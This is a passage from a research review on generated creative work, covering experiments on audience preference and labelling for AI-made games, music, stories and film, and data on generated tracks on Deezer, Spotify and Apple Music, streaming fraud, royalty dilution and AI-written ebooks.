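Conlon and Schwardmann used computer games and real money to test, in one study, whether people recognize generated work, whether they prefer it to human work, and how labels affect them. Of their 1,025 American participants, 296 both designed and bought games, 549 only bought them, and 180 only designed them. The last group worked as game developers, graphic designers or content creators.

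Every human designer used an AI coding agent to improve a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks. They sent the agent three rounds of messages and played each new version before asking for more changes. For the generated games, another AI model wrote one message to the same agent and could not test the result.

Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain original. The experimenters then drew a random price, and a buyer whose maximum was higher paid that price and got the game. Buyers had no reason to overstate or understate their maximum, because it affected whether they got the game but not the price they paid.

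Buyers in the first study valued the generated games at 47 cents on average and the amateurs' games at 37 cents. When a separate group of buyers compared the professionals' games with generated ones, the professionals' games also did worse, but the gap was about half as large in standard deviations. That group rated the generated games as more fun, polished and creative than both the amateurs' and the professionals' games.

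Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that the AI won partly by having more ideas. Its single message averaged 235 words, while professionals wrote 89 words per game over all three rounds and amateurs wrote 60. Amateurs had expected to beat the AI by 9 cents and professionals by 17, but after reading its idea, they predicted on average that its game would sell for more than their own. Watching the AI at work improved people's later games, but those still sold for less than the generated ones.

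Conlon and Schwardmann ranked buyers' valuations from lowest to highest and found that generated games led human-designed ones at every decile except the lowest, though not all of the leads in the later study were statistically significant. They found no group of outstanding designers who beat the AI's best games, although they had thought that hundreds of designers might vary more than one model with a fixed prompt, which would have given humans an advantage at the top.

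That is weaker evidence about hits than it may seem. The comparison stops at the 90th percentile, but a hit song is one in many thousands. Almost every game in the first study had only one buyer, so a high valuation could reflect the buyer's enthusiasm as much as the game's quality. The professionals had only three rounds of messages, so they had little chance to use skills that take weeks of work to show.

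Buyers could not tell generated games from human-designed ones. On average, they gave a generated game a 59.3 percent chance of being human-designed and a human-designed game a 58.2 percent chance. Labels identifying the designer made little difference to the price gap. Across the studies, generated games fetched 6.8 cents more than human-designed ones when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Buyers who saw labels remembered them correctly for 92.8 percent of games, so they had noticed them. Those who also learned that their payment would go to the human designer offered no more than the others.

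The 0.8-cent estimate of the label's effect is imprecise. The reported significance test implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so buyers may have had a moderate preference for human designers that the experiment did not detect. But any such preference was too weak to change the result, because buyers who knew that a game was generated still paid more for it.

Conlon and Schwardmann expect their findings to apply more to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs than to superstar markets. They also think familiarity between a maker and a customer might bring out a preference for human work that a label does not.

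### What a label changes

In music, the effect of an AI label seems to depend on the genre. In their second study, Friedrichsen and colleagues played electronic dance music, some of it with vocals, to 425 people and told only some of them that AI had made it. The label did not lower ratings of single songs or whole playlists. In the third study, the label reduced listeners' wish to hear a song again and the amount they would pay, mostly among pop listeners.

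Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, cite earlier evidence of bias against AI music in some genres. In experiments by Shank and colleagues, people liked electronic music just as much when they thought an AI had composed it, but liked classical music less. Another team found a bias against AI among Irish folk musicians, who value tradition highly. In Stammer and colleagues' own experiment, 178 people rated generated music from 15 subgenres. Their general attitude to AI was the best predictor of how much they liked the music, ahead of their personality and musical background.

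Labelling music as AI-made may weaken listeners' sense that a composer meant something by it. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, played 300 Americans eight piano clips, four composed by humans and four by AI, and labelled each clip "Human" or "AI" regardless of who had composed it. Participants imagined a story for 57 percent of the clips labelled human and 50 percent of those labelled AI. The stories for clips labelled AI were also slightly less engaging, averaging 3.23 out of 6 compared with 3.42 for clips labelled human. Whether a human or AI had actually composed the clip made no clear difference.

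Labels can also affect what people do after listening. *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026), from the University of Dayton, describes three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in general, 88 percent of people said they preferred human-made music. After less than a minute of listening, they rated the same generated song equally highly whether it was labeled AI or human. But they were still 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse music labeled AI, even when they enjoyed it. This reluctance could matter a great deal for an act that wants to become famous, since in Adler's account stars depend on fans who talk about them, though it hardly matters for background music.

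Other experiments found no penalty for an AI label. PsyPost reports that a small group of students in Singapore responded to pop songs with somewhat more positive emotions when the songs were labelled as AI-generated. *Know Your Author* (2026) found that short stories received average ratings of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, differences that could easily be due to chance.

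### What people say in surveys

Listeners seem more hostile to generated music in surveys than in most of the experiments. In both Deezer surveys, 80 percent wanted services to label generated music, and in 2026 they also wanted labels on AI-assisted tracks. In 2025, 40 percent of people who stream music said they would skip a fully generated track without listening, and 45 percent wanted to filter out such tracks. By 2026, the share who wanted a filter had fallen to 41 percent, but the share who said they would listen to generated music at least once had also fallen, from 66 to 61 percent.

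Americans' views changed the most. The share who considered AI a valuable tool for making music fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37 percent, Wendel reports. In Brazil the share was 61 percent. Deezer has a commercial interest in these surveys because it advertises itself as the service that labels generated music, but unease also grew in Luminate's data. The share of people with positive views of AI in music minus the share with negative views fell from −13 percent in May 2025 to −20 percent in November, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. About a third of people were indifferent.

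These answers may overstate how much people would avoid generated music in practice, because listeners can't skip generated songs on principle unless they know which songs are generated. Among new Deezer users, 57 percent had a generated track in their playlists, and some of them would very likely have told Ipsos that they always skip such music.

### Film and television

Few comparable experiments cover film and television, and they use pitches, advertisements and short clips instead of finished films or episodes. In *The reel deal?*, Crosby and McKenzie (2025) gave 500 Americans AI-generated film ideas, each with a synopsis, director and leading cast. Half of the participants knew where the ideas came from. Knowing made no clear difference to how much they expected to enjoy the film, or to how likely they were to watch it in a cinema, rent it or stream it, according to the researchers'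 article for Stuff (2025). But because the pitches included a director and cast, they still described films made by people. The study is evidence that audiences accept AI in the development of films, but it does not show whether they would accept generated actors.

Advanced Television describes a survey in which viewers welcomed AI that helps them find something to watch but were uncomfortable with generated actors and performances. Even people who were otherwise comfortable with AI felt this way.

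Audiences seem to care more about who made a work of art than who made an advertisement, which people rarely watch because they admire its maker. The research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video ads with 900 Americans, including one that stayed on screen throughout. None significantly reduced how much people liked the ad or how well made they thought it was, according to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*. For art, the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* cites an experiment in which people found identical pieces of video art or music more emotionally arousing when they believed the artist was human.

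The students Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell real video clips from ones made with the 2025 versions of Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora. Participants were right 52.4 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The exact figure means little, because the clips were silent and the students recruited whoever they could. A short clip also leaves little room for the mistakes that could spoil a two-hour film, such as a character whose face or motives change between scenes.

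### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between what people say about generated work and what they will pay for it. Abel and Johnson (2025) measured both with one story in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They had GPT-4 write the story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans, half of whom believed that Brown had written it. They stopped the story in the middle and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the rest.

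Readers who knew that an AI had written the story rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity and literary merit. But they offered almost exactly as much money (within 0.2 cents on average) and work as other readers, and spent about as long reading. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, yet even among them the label made no significant difference to the money or work they offered. Abel and Johnson point out that people made their offers after starting the story, so a label might still put readers off beginning one. The offers were also private, and some people might pay extra in public to be seen supporting human writers.

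Payment does not explain everything, because Friedrichsen and colleagues found that the AI label lowered what people would pay for music. The type of work probably matters too. Pop listeners may hear a song as a message from the singer, whereas someone who plays a falling-blocks game for a minute has little reason to wonder what its designer felt. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers also chose between two kinds of game that both involved AI, so someone who dislikes AI in creative work might have objected to both and had little reason to pay more for the one with a human designer.

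The experiments also tested models of very different ages. Stammer and colleagues used Suno 3.5, and Abel and Johnson used GPT-4, while the games came from an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model. Output from newer models should do better when people choose without labels, but whether the effect of labels will shrink is harder to predict. If people mark down generated songs because they expect them to be bad, better songs should gradually change their minds, but better songs won't help if people object that no person made them.

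None of these experiments tested whether fans would choose a generated substitute over an artist they love. Abel and Johnson came closest by giving readers a short biography of Brown, but reading a biography cannot replace years of following an author's work. Surveys suggest that people object more when a favourite is involved. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 54 percent said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a whole track with little human involvement, while 45 percent would accept AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Luminate found the strongest dislike for new generated songs that imitate an existing artist. If fans act on these views, stars have some protection that the unknown designers and songwriters in the experiments lacked, but nobody has yet tested this with fans spending their own money.

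## How much listening and money has generated music taken?

Streaming services receive millions of generated tracks, but listeners play very little of this music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer, a French service that scans new uploads with its own detector, receives nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of its new music on peak days, but only 1 to 3 percent of plays.

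Uploads of generated tracks to Deezer grew quickly and then levelled off. Deezer was receiving 10,000 a day when it started counting in early 2025 and 30,000 by that September, according to its *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025). Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* gives 60,000 for January 2026 and 75,000 for April. The figure reached 90,000 in June and was about the same in October.

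Musicians are still releasing their own work. Ingham (2026), in *The AI Music Streaming Flood*, calculates from Deezer's figures that uploads of human-made tracks rose from about 90,000 a day in January 2025 to about 95,000 in April 2026. Total uploads rose by about 70 percent over the same period, and nearly all of the increase was generated music.

Apple Music reports a similar gap between uploads and plays. Oliver Schusser, one of its vice presidents, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks it receives are entirely generated and that these tracks get less than 0.5 percent of listening (AppleInsider, *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*). Apple also has its own detector but has published little about how well it works.

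Deezer found that up to 85 percent of plays of generated music on its service in 2025 were fraudulent, which typically means that someone had software play the tracks to collect royalties. If the same proportion holds for 2026, real listening to generated music makes up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays on Deezer, close to Apple's figure.

### Play counts on Spotify

Spotify does not publish a figure for generated music, so Wu and colleagues at the University of Chicago estimated one. They started from a list of 256 million Spotify tracks scraped by the activist group Anna's Archive. Removing duplicates left 185 million, of which 53 million came out in or after January 2024, around when Suno and Udio arrived. To avoid downloading the songs, the researchers looked each one up on Deezer and copied Deezer's label for whether it was generated. They found 40.7 million of the newer tracks. They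 checked 1,000 albums by hand and found that 99.6 percent had been matched correctly.

Generated tracks rose from less than 1 percent of weekly releases in January 2024 to more than 40 percent in November 2025. They already made up 5.1 percent of the whole catalogue, or about 9 million tracks. The next table shows how many plays the newer tracks received between January and May 2026:

| Plays in five months | Generated tracks | Human tracks |
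|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 92.7% | 67.5% |
| At least 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| At least 10 million | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

Generated music lags furthest behind human music among the most-played tracks. A human track was ten times as likely as a generated one to pass 100,000 plays, and a hundred times as likely to pass 10 million. Roughly 20 generated tracks passed 10 million plays, compared with about 6,000 human ones. Part of the gap comes from fame and promotion, since the human tracks include new releases by established stars, and few generated acts have a label or a fan base.

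Generated music does better at a modest level of success. Wu and colleagues call a track a hit if it gets at least 6,000 plays a month, which they estimate is worth about $200 a year. In the latest month they counted, 8,475 newly released generated tracks became hits, compared with a monthly average of 72,000 human tracks in late 2025. So about one in ten new hits was generated.

The researchers estimate that generated music earned about 0.3 percent of Spotify's royalties in each of the five months, for a total of $13.4 million. Only about 7 percent of generated tracks had enough plays to earn anything. Three-quarters of those earned less than $10, and 1,632 tracks earned more than $1,000.

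Averaged over all 9 million tracks, the royalties still come to about $1.50 each, while a track costs about two cents to generate and deliver. That is a strong incentive to upload more, even though the average is a poor guide to what the next track will earn. Wu and colleagues separately examined 9,891 acts that released at least 30 tracks a month, one of which had uploaded more than 60,000. By October 2025, such acts were releasing most new generated tracks. The large majority of these acts earned nothing in January 2026, and releasing more tracks did not reliably bring in more money.

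### Do listeners come back?

In Adler's theory, stardom depends on returning fans. Wu and colleagues also looked for such fans by comparing the tracks an act released before its first big success with those it released afterwards. The median number of plays per day was 16 times as high for the later tracks among human musicians, but only 5 times as high among generated acts.

This suggests that listeners are less likely to follow a generated act, but the comparison favours human musicians. A big success here means a track in the top 1 percent of its own category, and the top 1 percent of human tracks have far more plays than the top 1 percent of generated ones. A bigger success would bring in more new fans whoever made it. A better test would compare human and generated acts whose first successes were about the same size.

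Deezer's research team wondered whether generated music was becoming a scene of its own or winning over younger listeners, but by August 2025 they had found neither. Manuel Moussallam, the company's head of research, described much of what they were detecting as essentially spam (Michigan Public, 2025).

### How reliable are the Spotify figures?

All the estimates depend on Deezer's detector. Deezer says the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. But Wu and colleagues got 20 out of 20 generated songs past it after altering them with techniques such as compression, added reverb or a small pitch change. The study counts any such song as human. Deezer told the researchers it had seen little evidence of people trying to fool the detector, though it would not see the successful attempts. If disguised tracks had as many plays as the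 labelled ones, generated music's share of royalties would be 0.6 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

The researchers also could not label 12.3 million tracks, most of them from countries such as India and Russia where Deezer is unavailable, and they could not include generated tracks that Spotify had already deleted. But some of the plays they counted probably came from bots, so real listening could be lower than the estimate.

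Generated tracks' share of all plays also understates how well they compete with other new music, because more than half of the song streams in Luminate's American sample went to older music. Their share of newer music streams alone would be at least twice as large, though still small.

### What the charts measured

Several generated or partly generated acts made news in 2025 and early 2026 by reaching a chart. Some of those charts take far fewer listeners to reach than others.

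"Walk My Walk", a song by the generated country singer Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. The chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, and roughly 3,000 sales were enough to top it. A small group of enthusiasts could buy that many copies, as could the song's maker for a few thousand dollars.

Xania Monet, an R&B singer with a generated voice and image, topped a similar download chart and then entered Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart at around number 30. That chart measures how often radio stations play a song, so Monet's place on it is evidence that programmers accepted the music, but not that listeners sought it out. The poet Telisha Jones writes Monet's lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into songs, so the songs are arguably AI-assisted rather than generated.

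In the summer of 2025, the rock band The Velvet Sundown attracted millions of Spotify streams within weeks while posing as human. According to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026), its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist, and in other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. Spotify counts anyone who hears a song that way as a monthly listener, even if they never learn the band's name.

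The best evidence of real popularity comes from Sweden, where "Jag vet, du är inte min", by an act called Jacub, topped Spotify's national chart in January 2026. That chart counts daily plays in a single country, so it is hard to top without a large audience. The song had about five million streams when the Swedish record industry barred it from the official national chart for being mainly AI-generated. Its producers said experienced songwriters had used AI as a tool. If they were right, the song shows that music with a synthetic voice can become a hit, but not that a short prompt is enough to make one.

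These cases show that some people will listen to generated music, but none comes near the biggest global hits, which get more than a billion plays a year. Billboard now uses Deezer's detector to check which songs on its charts are generated, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). In Deezer's latest survey, 60 percent of people who stream music wanted generated songs kept off the main charts.

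### How a generated play reduces other musicians' royalties

Under pro rata payment, a musician with $n$ plays out of $N$ receives $Rn/N$ from a royalty pool of $R$. If generated tracks add $g$ plays and the pool stays the same, the payment becomes

$$\frac{Rn}{N+g}$$

The musician loses the fraction $g/(N+g)$ of their royalties, which is generated music's share of all plays. If that share is 3 percent, every human musician on the service loses 3 percent, from the biggest star to a band with a few thousand plays.

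Suppose a pool of $1 million covers 97 million plays, and a singer has 970,000 of them:

| Generated plays | Plays sharing the pool | Singer's income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 million | $10,000 |
| 3 million extra, all counted | 100 million | $9,700 |
| 3 million extra, of which the service removes 85% as fraudulent | 97.45 million | $9,954 |

A fake play costs the singer as much as a real one unless the service catches it. With good fraud detection, the singer in this example loses $46 instead of $300. At the 0.3 percent that Wu and colleagues estimate for Spotify, the singer would lose $30.

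The losses would be divided differently if the 3 million generated plays directly replaced music by ten pianists with 300,000 plays each. The total would stay at 97 million and the singer would still earn $10,000, but each pianist would lose about $3,100, which is everything they earned from the service. A small overall share for generated music can therefore coincide with serious losses in one genre, and neither Deezer nor Apple has published shares by genre.

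### Streaming fraud

An account that plays music nonstop can take much more out of the royalty pool than it puts in. It can play 14,400 three-minute tracks in a 30-day month. The hit threshold used by Wu and colleagues implies about 0.28 cents a play, so those plays would earn about $40. A $12 subscription adds only about $8 to the pool, and the other $32 comes out of royalties for musicians whom real people played. Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* mentions artificially short tracks as another trick, which would let the same account collect even more.

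Fraudsters want many songs with a few plays each, because a single unknown song with millions of plays would attract attention. Music generators can supply the songs almost for free. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having bots play hundreds of thousands of generated songs.

Most fraudulent streams on Deezer, however, were of tracks that were not generated. Deezer found that 8 percent of all its streams were fraudulent in 2025. If generated tracks made up 3 percent of streams and 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, generated tracks would account for about a third of the fraud (2.6 of the 8 percentage points). At a 1 percent share, they would account for about a ninth.

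Deezer removes fraudulent plays before it divides the pool, so the ones it catches cost musicians nothing. Apple Music also fines the people responsible. RouteNote's *Apple Music two billion fraudulent streams in 2025* reports that the fines have doubled from 5 to 25 percent of the royalties involved to 10 to 50 percent. Schusser credits the penalties with a 60 percent reduction in fraud over time. Apple can count only the fraud it detects, so more probably remains than that figure implies.

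### The 1,000-play threshold and user-centric payment

Spotify's 1,000-play threshold limits how much generated tracks dilute royalties, because most of them never reach it. The rule also makes it harder for fraudsters to spread fake plays thinly across many tracks.

The 1,000-play threshold is a weak deterrent to honest uploaders. At 0.28 cents a play, a track that just reaches it earns about $2.80. Someone who pays two cents a track breaks even if one track in 140 reaches the threshold, and Wu and colleagues found that about one in 14 does. A musician who spent $500 on a recording that gets 900 plays loses more from the rule than someone who uploads thousands of generated songs.

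Wu and colleagues suggest that distributors charge by the track instead of by the year. CD Baby already does, at $9.99 per track. A track needs about 3,600 plays to cover that fee, so uploading thousands in the hope of one success would be very expensive. The fee hardly matters to a band that releases ten songs a year. Bans by distributors have been less effective. When the researchers submitted eight generated songs to each of 11 distributors, four of the five that prohibited such music approved all eight.

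User-centric payment divides each subscriber's money only among the music that subscriber plays, so no account can direct more than it paid in. Suppose two subscribers each add $8 to the pool. Anna plays 50 songs by a favourite singer, and Ben leaves generated piano music on for 950 plays. Under pro rata payment, which divides the pool by share of total plays, the singer gets 5 percent of the $16, or 80 cents, and the maker of the piano music gets $15.20. Under user-centric payment, each gets $8.

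The same rule makes the all-day bot account unprofitable. The fraudster spends $12 on the subscription and can collect at most the $8 that the account pays in. Stolen accounts would still be worth using because someone else pays for them. SoundCloud has paid some independent artists using a version of this method since 2021, but the largest services have kept pro rata payment.

User-centric payment doesn't protect musicians whose own audience switches to generated music. If Ben used to listen to a human pianist, that pianist loses the whole $8. Stars whose fans play them constantly also earn less under user-centric payment than under pro rata payment, which rewards the extra plays.

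### Background playlists

Generated music seems most likely to replace human music in background listening. Well before good song generators existed, Spotify filled many background playlists with cheap music through a programme it called Perfect Fit Content. The journalist Liz Pelly documented this in the article "The Ghosts in the Machine" (*Harper's Magazine*, 2025) and the book *Mood Machine*.

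According to Pelly, production companies paid musicians a flat fee for many simple tracks, released them under invented names, and supplied them to Spotify on terms that improved its profit margins. Spotify staff monitored how much of this music each playlist contained. By 2023, more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus" and "Cocktail Jazz", consisted almost entirely of such tracks. The Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* had earlier traced music by more than 500 supposed artists to about 20 songwriters.

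Spotify told Pelly that it did not encourage its editors to add these tracks to playlists. When similar accusations first circulated in 2017, the company said it had never created fake artists, owned no rights to the music, and paid royalties on everything in its playlists. These replies do not contradict Pelly's main finding, because a service can pay royalties on every track and still save money by choosing tracks with lower royalty rates.

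Pelly's investigation shows that a streaming service could replace the musicians on a popular playlist without driving its listeners away. People composed and played the music Pelly investigated, so this is not evidence about generated work, but the same could happen with generated tracks, which would cost even less to make. There is no good public evidence that Spotify has replaced musicians with generated tracks on its own playlists.

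Spotify has welcomed the growth of generated music, but it now says it wants its recommendations to favour human artists. Its co-chief executive Gustav Söderström told investors in April 2026 that the growing supply of generated music is good for the company because it makes recommendations more important, Ingham reports. Spotify is also preparing a remix tool, licensed by Universal Music Group, that another executive said could turn one song into 100,000.

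### Taste or platform rules?

Low listening figures do not show that audiences dislike generated music if the services keep it out of sight. Deezer itself says the share of plays is low because it excludes generated tracks from its recommendations and from the playlists its editors compile. The rules differ a great deal between services. The table combines company announcements with details from *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026), *Apple Music’s Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) and Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*:

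| Service | Treatment of fully generated music |
|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels it and never recommends it; deletes tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months |
| Spotify | Pays normal royalties; since September 2026, does not recommend artists it identifies as "AI Personas" unless a user follows them |
| Apple Music | Requires suppliers to declare it and announced a "Made With AI" label for listeners |
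| Tidal | Allows it but pays no royalties |
| Bandcamp | Bans it |

Spotify says its AI Persona badge "is about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made", which leaves a large gap. Its reviewers look for photorealistic images of people who don't exist, so someone who uploads generated piano music under a plain name with a picture of a lake might escape the badge. Such music suits background playlists better than a fake pop star's songs do.

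The Chicago study's play counts end in May 2026, before Spotify stopped recommending AI Personas. Spotify already had a filter against mass uploads, but it did not exclude music just for being generated. Generated music still received only about 0.3 percent of royalties. Deezer's rules therefore cannot fully explain the low listening, because listening was about as low on Spotify, which did not have those rules.

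In practice, though, Spotify's recommendations favoured human music. Wu and colleagues mapped 3.5 billion links between 33 million tracks, where a link from one track to another means that Spotify suggests the second after the first. Generated tracks made up 1.2 percent of the map. Spotify suggested no generated tracks after 84 percent of human tracks. After most generated tracks, it suggested other generated ones, and similarity of genre did not explain this.

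The researchers then simulated 500,000 one-hour sessions in which a listener starts with a popular human song and accepts 20 suggestions in a row. Only 4.4 percent of the sessions included a generated track. If Spotify had suggested tracks from the map at random, the figure would have been about 21 percent. But once a session reached a generated track, the next track was also generated 39 percent of the time, so someone who falls asleep with the music on could hear a lot of generated music.

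It is hard to tell cause from effect in these links. Spotify bases its suggestions partly on what people skip and replay, so the pattern may reflect listeners' taste. But a track that Spotify rarely suggests has few chances to attract listeners, as the Music Lab experiments showed for songs at the bottom of a list. The Velvet Sundown found a large audience while Discover Weekly was suggesting its songs. Deezer's new subscribers also brought generated tracks with them, which shows that users of other services had been finding and saving such music.

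Deezer could test this by recommending generated tracks to a random group of its users and measuring how often they skip them. Spotify's policy change offers a rougher test. If plays of AI Personas fell sharply after September 2026 while other new artists' plays stayed the same, most of the Personas' audience must have come from recommendations. Spotify has not released those figures.

Generated music has had few large hits so far, probably more because it lacks loyal fans than because of platform rules. Spotify allowed generated acts to spread for most of 2025, and only a few succeeded. Rules could matter much more for background music. If Deezer's exclusion had cut real listening to generated music by two-thirds, lifting it would raise generated music's share of plays from 0.15–0.45 percent to about 0.5–1.4 percent.

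### The CISAC forecast so far

The best-known forecast of losses comes from a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy, published in December 2024 by CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. The study estimated that generative AI would put 24 percent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or about €4 billion a year. It also forecast that generated music would by then take about 20 percent of streaming revenue and about 60 percent of the revenue of music libraries, which license ready-made tracks for advertisements, videos and television. Both CISAC, which campaigns for creators' rights, and Deezer, which contributed to the study and sells a detector for generated music, have reasons to stress the danger.

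The streaming forecast looks much too high so far. To get from 0.3 percent of Spotify's royalties in spring 2026 to 20 percent at the end of 2028, generated music's share would have to double about every five months. Growth that fast is possible. Deezer put generated music at about 0.5 percent of its streams in June 2025 and at 1 to 3 percent in April 2026, which means the share doubled every four to ten months. But the range was still 1 to 3 percent in October, and most of the earlier plays were fraudulent.

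Spotify's total royalty payments have also kept growing, from $10 billion in 2024 to about $11 billion in 2025. At the rate Wu and colleagues estimate, generated music earns about $32 million a year, or roughly a thirtieth of that increase. Creators may still have lost a little, since royalties might have grown slightly more without generated music, but the growth rules out a large loss from dilution on Spotify so far.

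None of these figures tests the forecast for music libraries. Streaming data doesn't show when a company generates the music for a training video instead of licensing it, or when a café replaces licensed recordings with generated ones. Composers who depend on such buyers could already be losing income while Spotify's payments to musicians continue to rise.

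## What happened when generated work entered the markets for books and stock images?

The best sales data on generated work come from ebooks and stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and publishers license. Amazon sells about two-thirds of the world's ebooks and shows a sales rank and a count of customer ratings for individual titles. One of the largest stock image sites has required artists to label generated pictures since December 2022, when it first agreed to sell them.

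### Three times as many books

Amazon received about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, link this growth to the spread of AI writing tools. Their paper is the latest revision of the one that gave the earlier formula for the best of many works.

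For a May 2026 revision, Reimers and Waldfogel ran previews of about 48,000 titles through the AI-text detector Pangram. They counted a title as an AI book unless Pangram classified its 1,000-word preview as entirely human. Only about 5 percent of previews mixed human and AI text, so most AI books had previews that were entirely generated. Pangram detected almost no AI text in books from before 2023, but AI books made up 23 percent of releases in 2023, 34 percent in 2024 and 53 percent in 2025.

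The number of releases supports these figures. If people had kept writing 100,000 books a month without AI, AI books would make up two-thirds of a month with 300,000 releases, and the detected share passed 60 percent during 2025.

Most AI books find few readers. Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings and projected how many each book would have six years after release. In older data, the correlation between a book's ratings and its sales reached about 0.6 after seven months. An AI book is projected to get 61 percent fewer ratings than a human book from the same category and month.

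Average use fell as generated books arrived, but the number of modestly used books rose. Suppose releases in a category go from 1,000 a month to 3,000. The average new book may have fewer readers than before while the 500th most popular has more, because it now ranks above 2,500 books instead of 500. Reimers and Waldfogel found such gains only below the top 200 books in each category and month.

These modestly popular books each reach hundreds of people, or at most a few thousand. In their January draft, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the 100th most popular book released in a category in a given month sells about 2,300 copies in five years, and the 1,000th about 400. Some of those sales are actually loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's $12-a-month subscription.

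AI books do badly partly because of who makes them. In eight smaller categories, including fantasy and US travel, more than 40 percent of recent books by new authors contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by authors who had published before 2023. Among these established authors, the less successful used AI more. AI books from 2025 had about 78 percent fewer ratings than human books, but only 29 percent fewer than human books by the same author. That remaining gap may exist because AI made the books worse, or because authors used it for the books they cared least about.

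### How much readers gained

A new book benefits readers only if some of them prefer it to what they would otherwise have chosen. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate this benefit with a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose among many products. In the model, each reader picks one of the year's new books or none. Economists infer a book's appeal from how many people choose it. They assume that tastes vary, so an unpopular book can still be the best match for somebody. The "nest" is the set of books, which compete more closely with one another than with other ways to spend time and money.

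The parameter $\sigma$ sets how closely books compete with one another. When $\sigma$ is near 1, a new book takes nearly all its readers from other books, and those readers gain little because they already had something almost as good. When $\sigma$ is lower, the new book attracts more people who would not have bought any of the others, and readers gain more. Reimers and Waldfogel's exercise is a calibration because they take the value of $\sigma$, 0.443, from their earlier research on book reviews instead of estimating it from the new data.

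If people choose new books only a small part of the time, the model's result comes close to

$$\text{gain} \approx \left(\frac{1}{1-a}\right)^{1-\sigma} - 1$$

where $a$ is the AI books' share of all use of that year's releases. With $a$ at 12 percent, the gain is about 7.4 percent. Reimers and Waldfogel's May estimate for 2025 was 7.2 percent, which implies that AI books had about 12 percent of the use, although they were 53 percent of the titles. The gain would be 9.8 percent if $\sigma$ were 0.25 and 3.2 percent if it were 0.75.

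Their estimate has shrunk since January, when they put the possible gain at a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the paper's publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives lower figures.

| Version | Comparison | Gain to readers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | Books from 2023–2025 with books from 2020–2022 | 21%, or 53% if releases triple |
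| NBER summary, May 2026 | The same | About 5%, or 10% if releases triple |
| May 2026 revision | Each year's releases with and without AI books | 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024, 7.2% in 2025 |
| Latest revision | The contribution of AI books | "only modestly" |

In their January draft, Reimers and Waldfogel compared whole periods without detecting AI text, so they attributed every change between them to AI, including any increase in books that people wrote unaided. The May revision separates out the AI books. But the NBER summary gives much lower figures than the January draft for the same comparison, so part of the drop in the figures also comes from a recalculation.

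Even the smaller figure may overstate how much readers gain from AI books. It leaves out the time readers spend sorting through three times as many releases. It also covers only one year's new books, while readers can choose from everything already in print, so the gain across all reading is smaller. Reimers and Waldfogel also had to project six years of ratings for the newest titles from a few months of data.

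### Self-published novels

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, had better sales data but on a narrower market. A large publisher gave them daily Amazon sales and prices for 14,419 novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. Nearly all were self-published romances, thrillers, fantasies and other genre fiction. The researchers left out books that had hardly sold and ran the full text of the rest, passage by passage, through the AI-text detector Pangram.

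They classified a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than 25 percent of its passages. Some of these AI-heavy books are therefore AI-assisted rather than generated. The next table shows how each group sold up to 90 days after release, including advance orders:

| | No AI text | Up to 25% AI text | More than 25% AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of titles | 62.9% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
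| Share of copies sold | 71.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of revenue | 72.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Share of the best-selling 5% of titles | 73% | 17% | 10% |

Books with more than half their passages flagged are closer to generated work. They made up 15 percent of titles and 7.9 percent of sales.

The AI-heavy books' share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of that period, they made up 31 percent of the books newly entering each genre's top 25.

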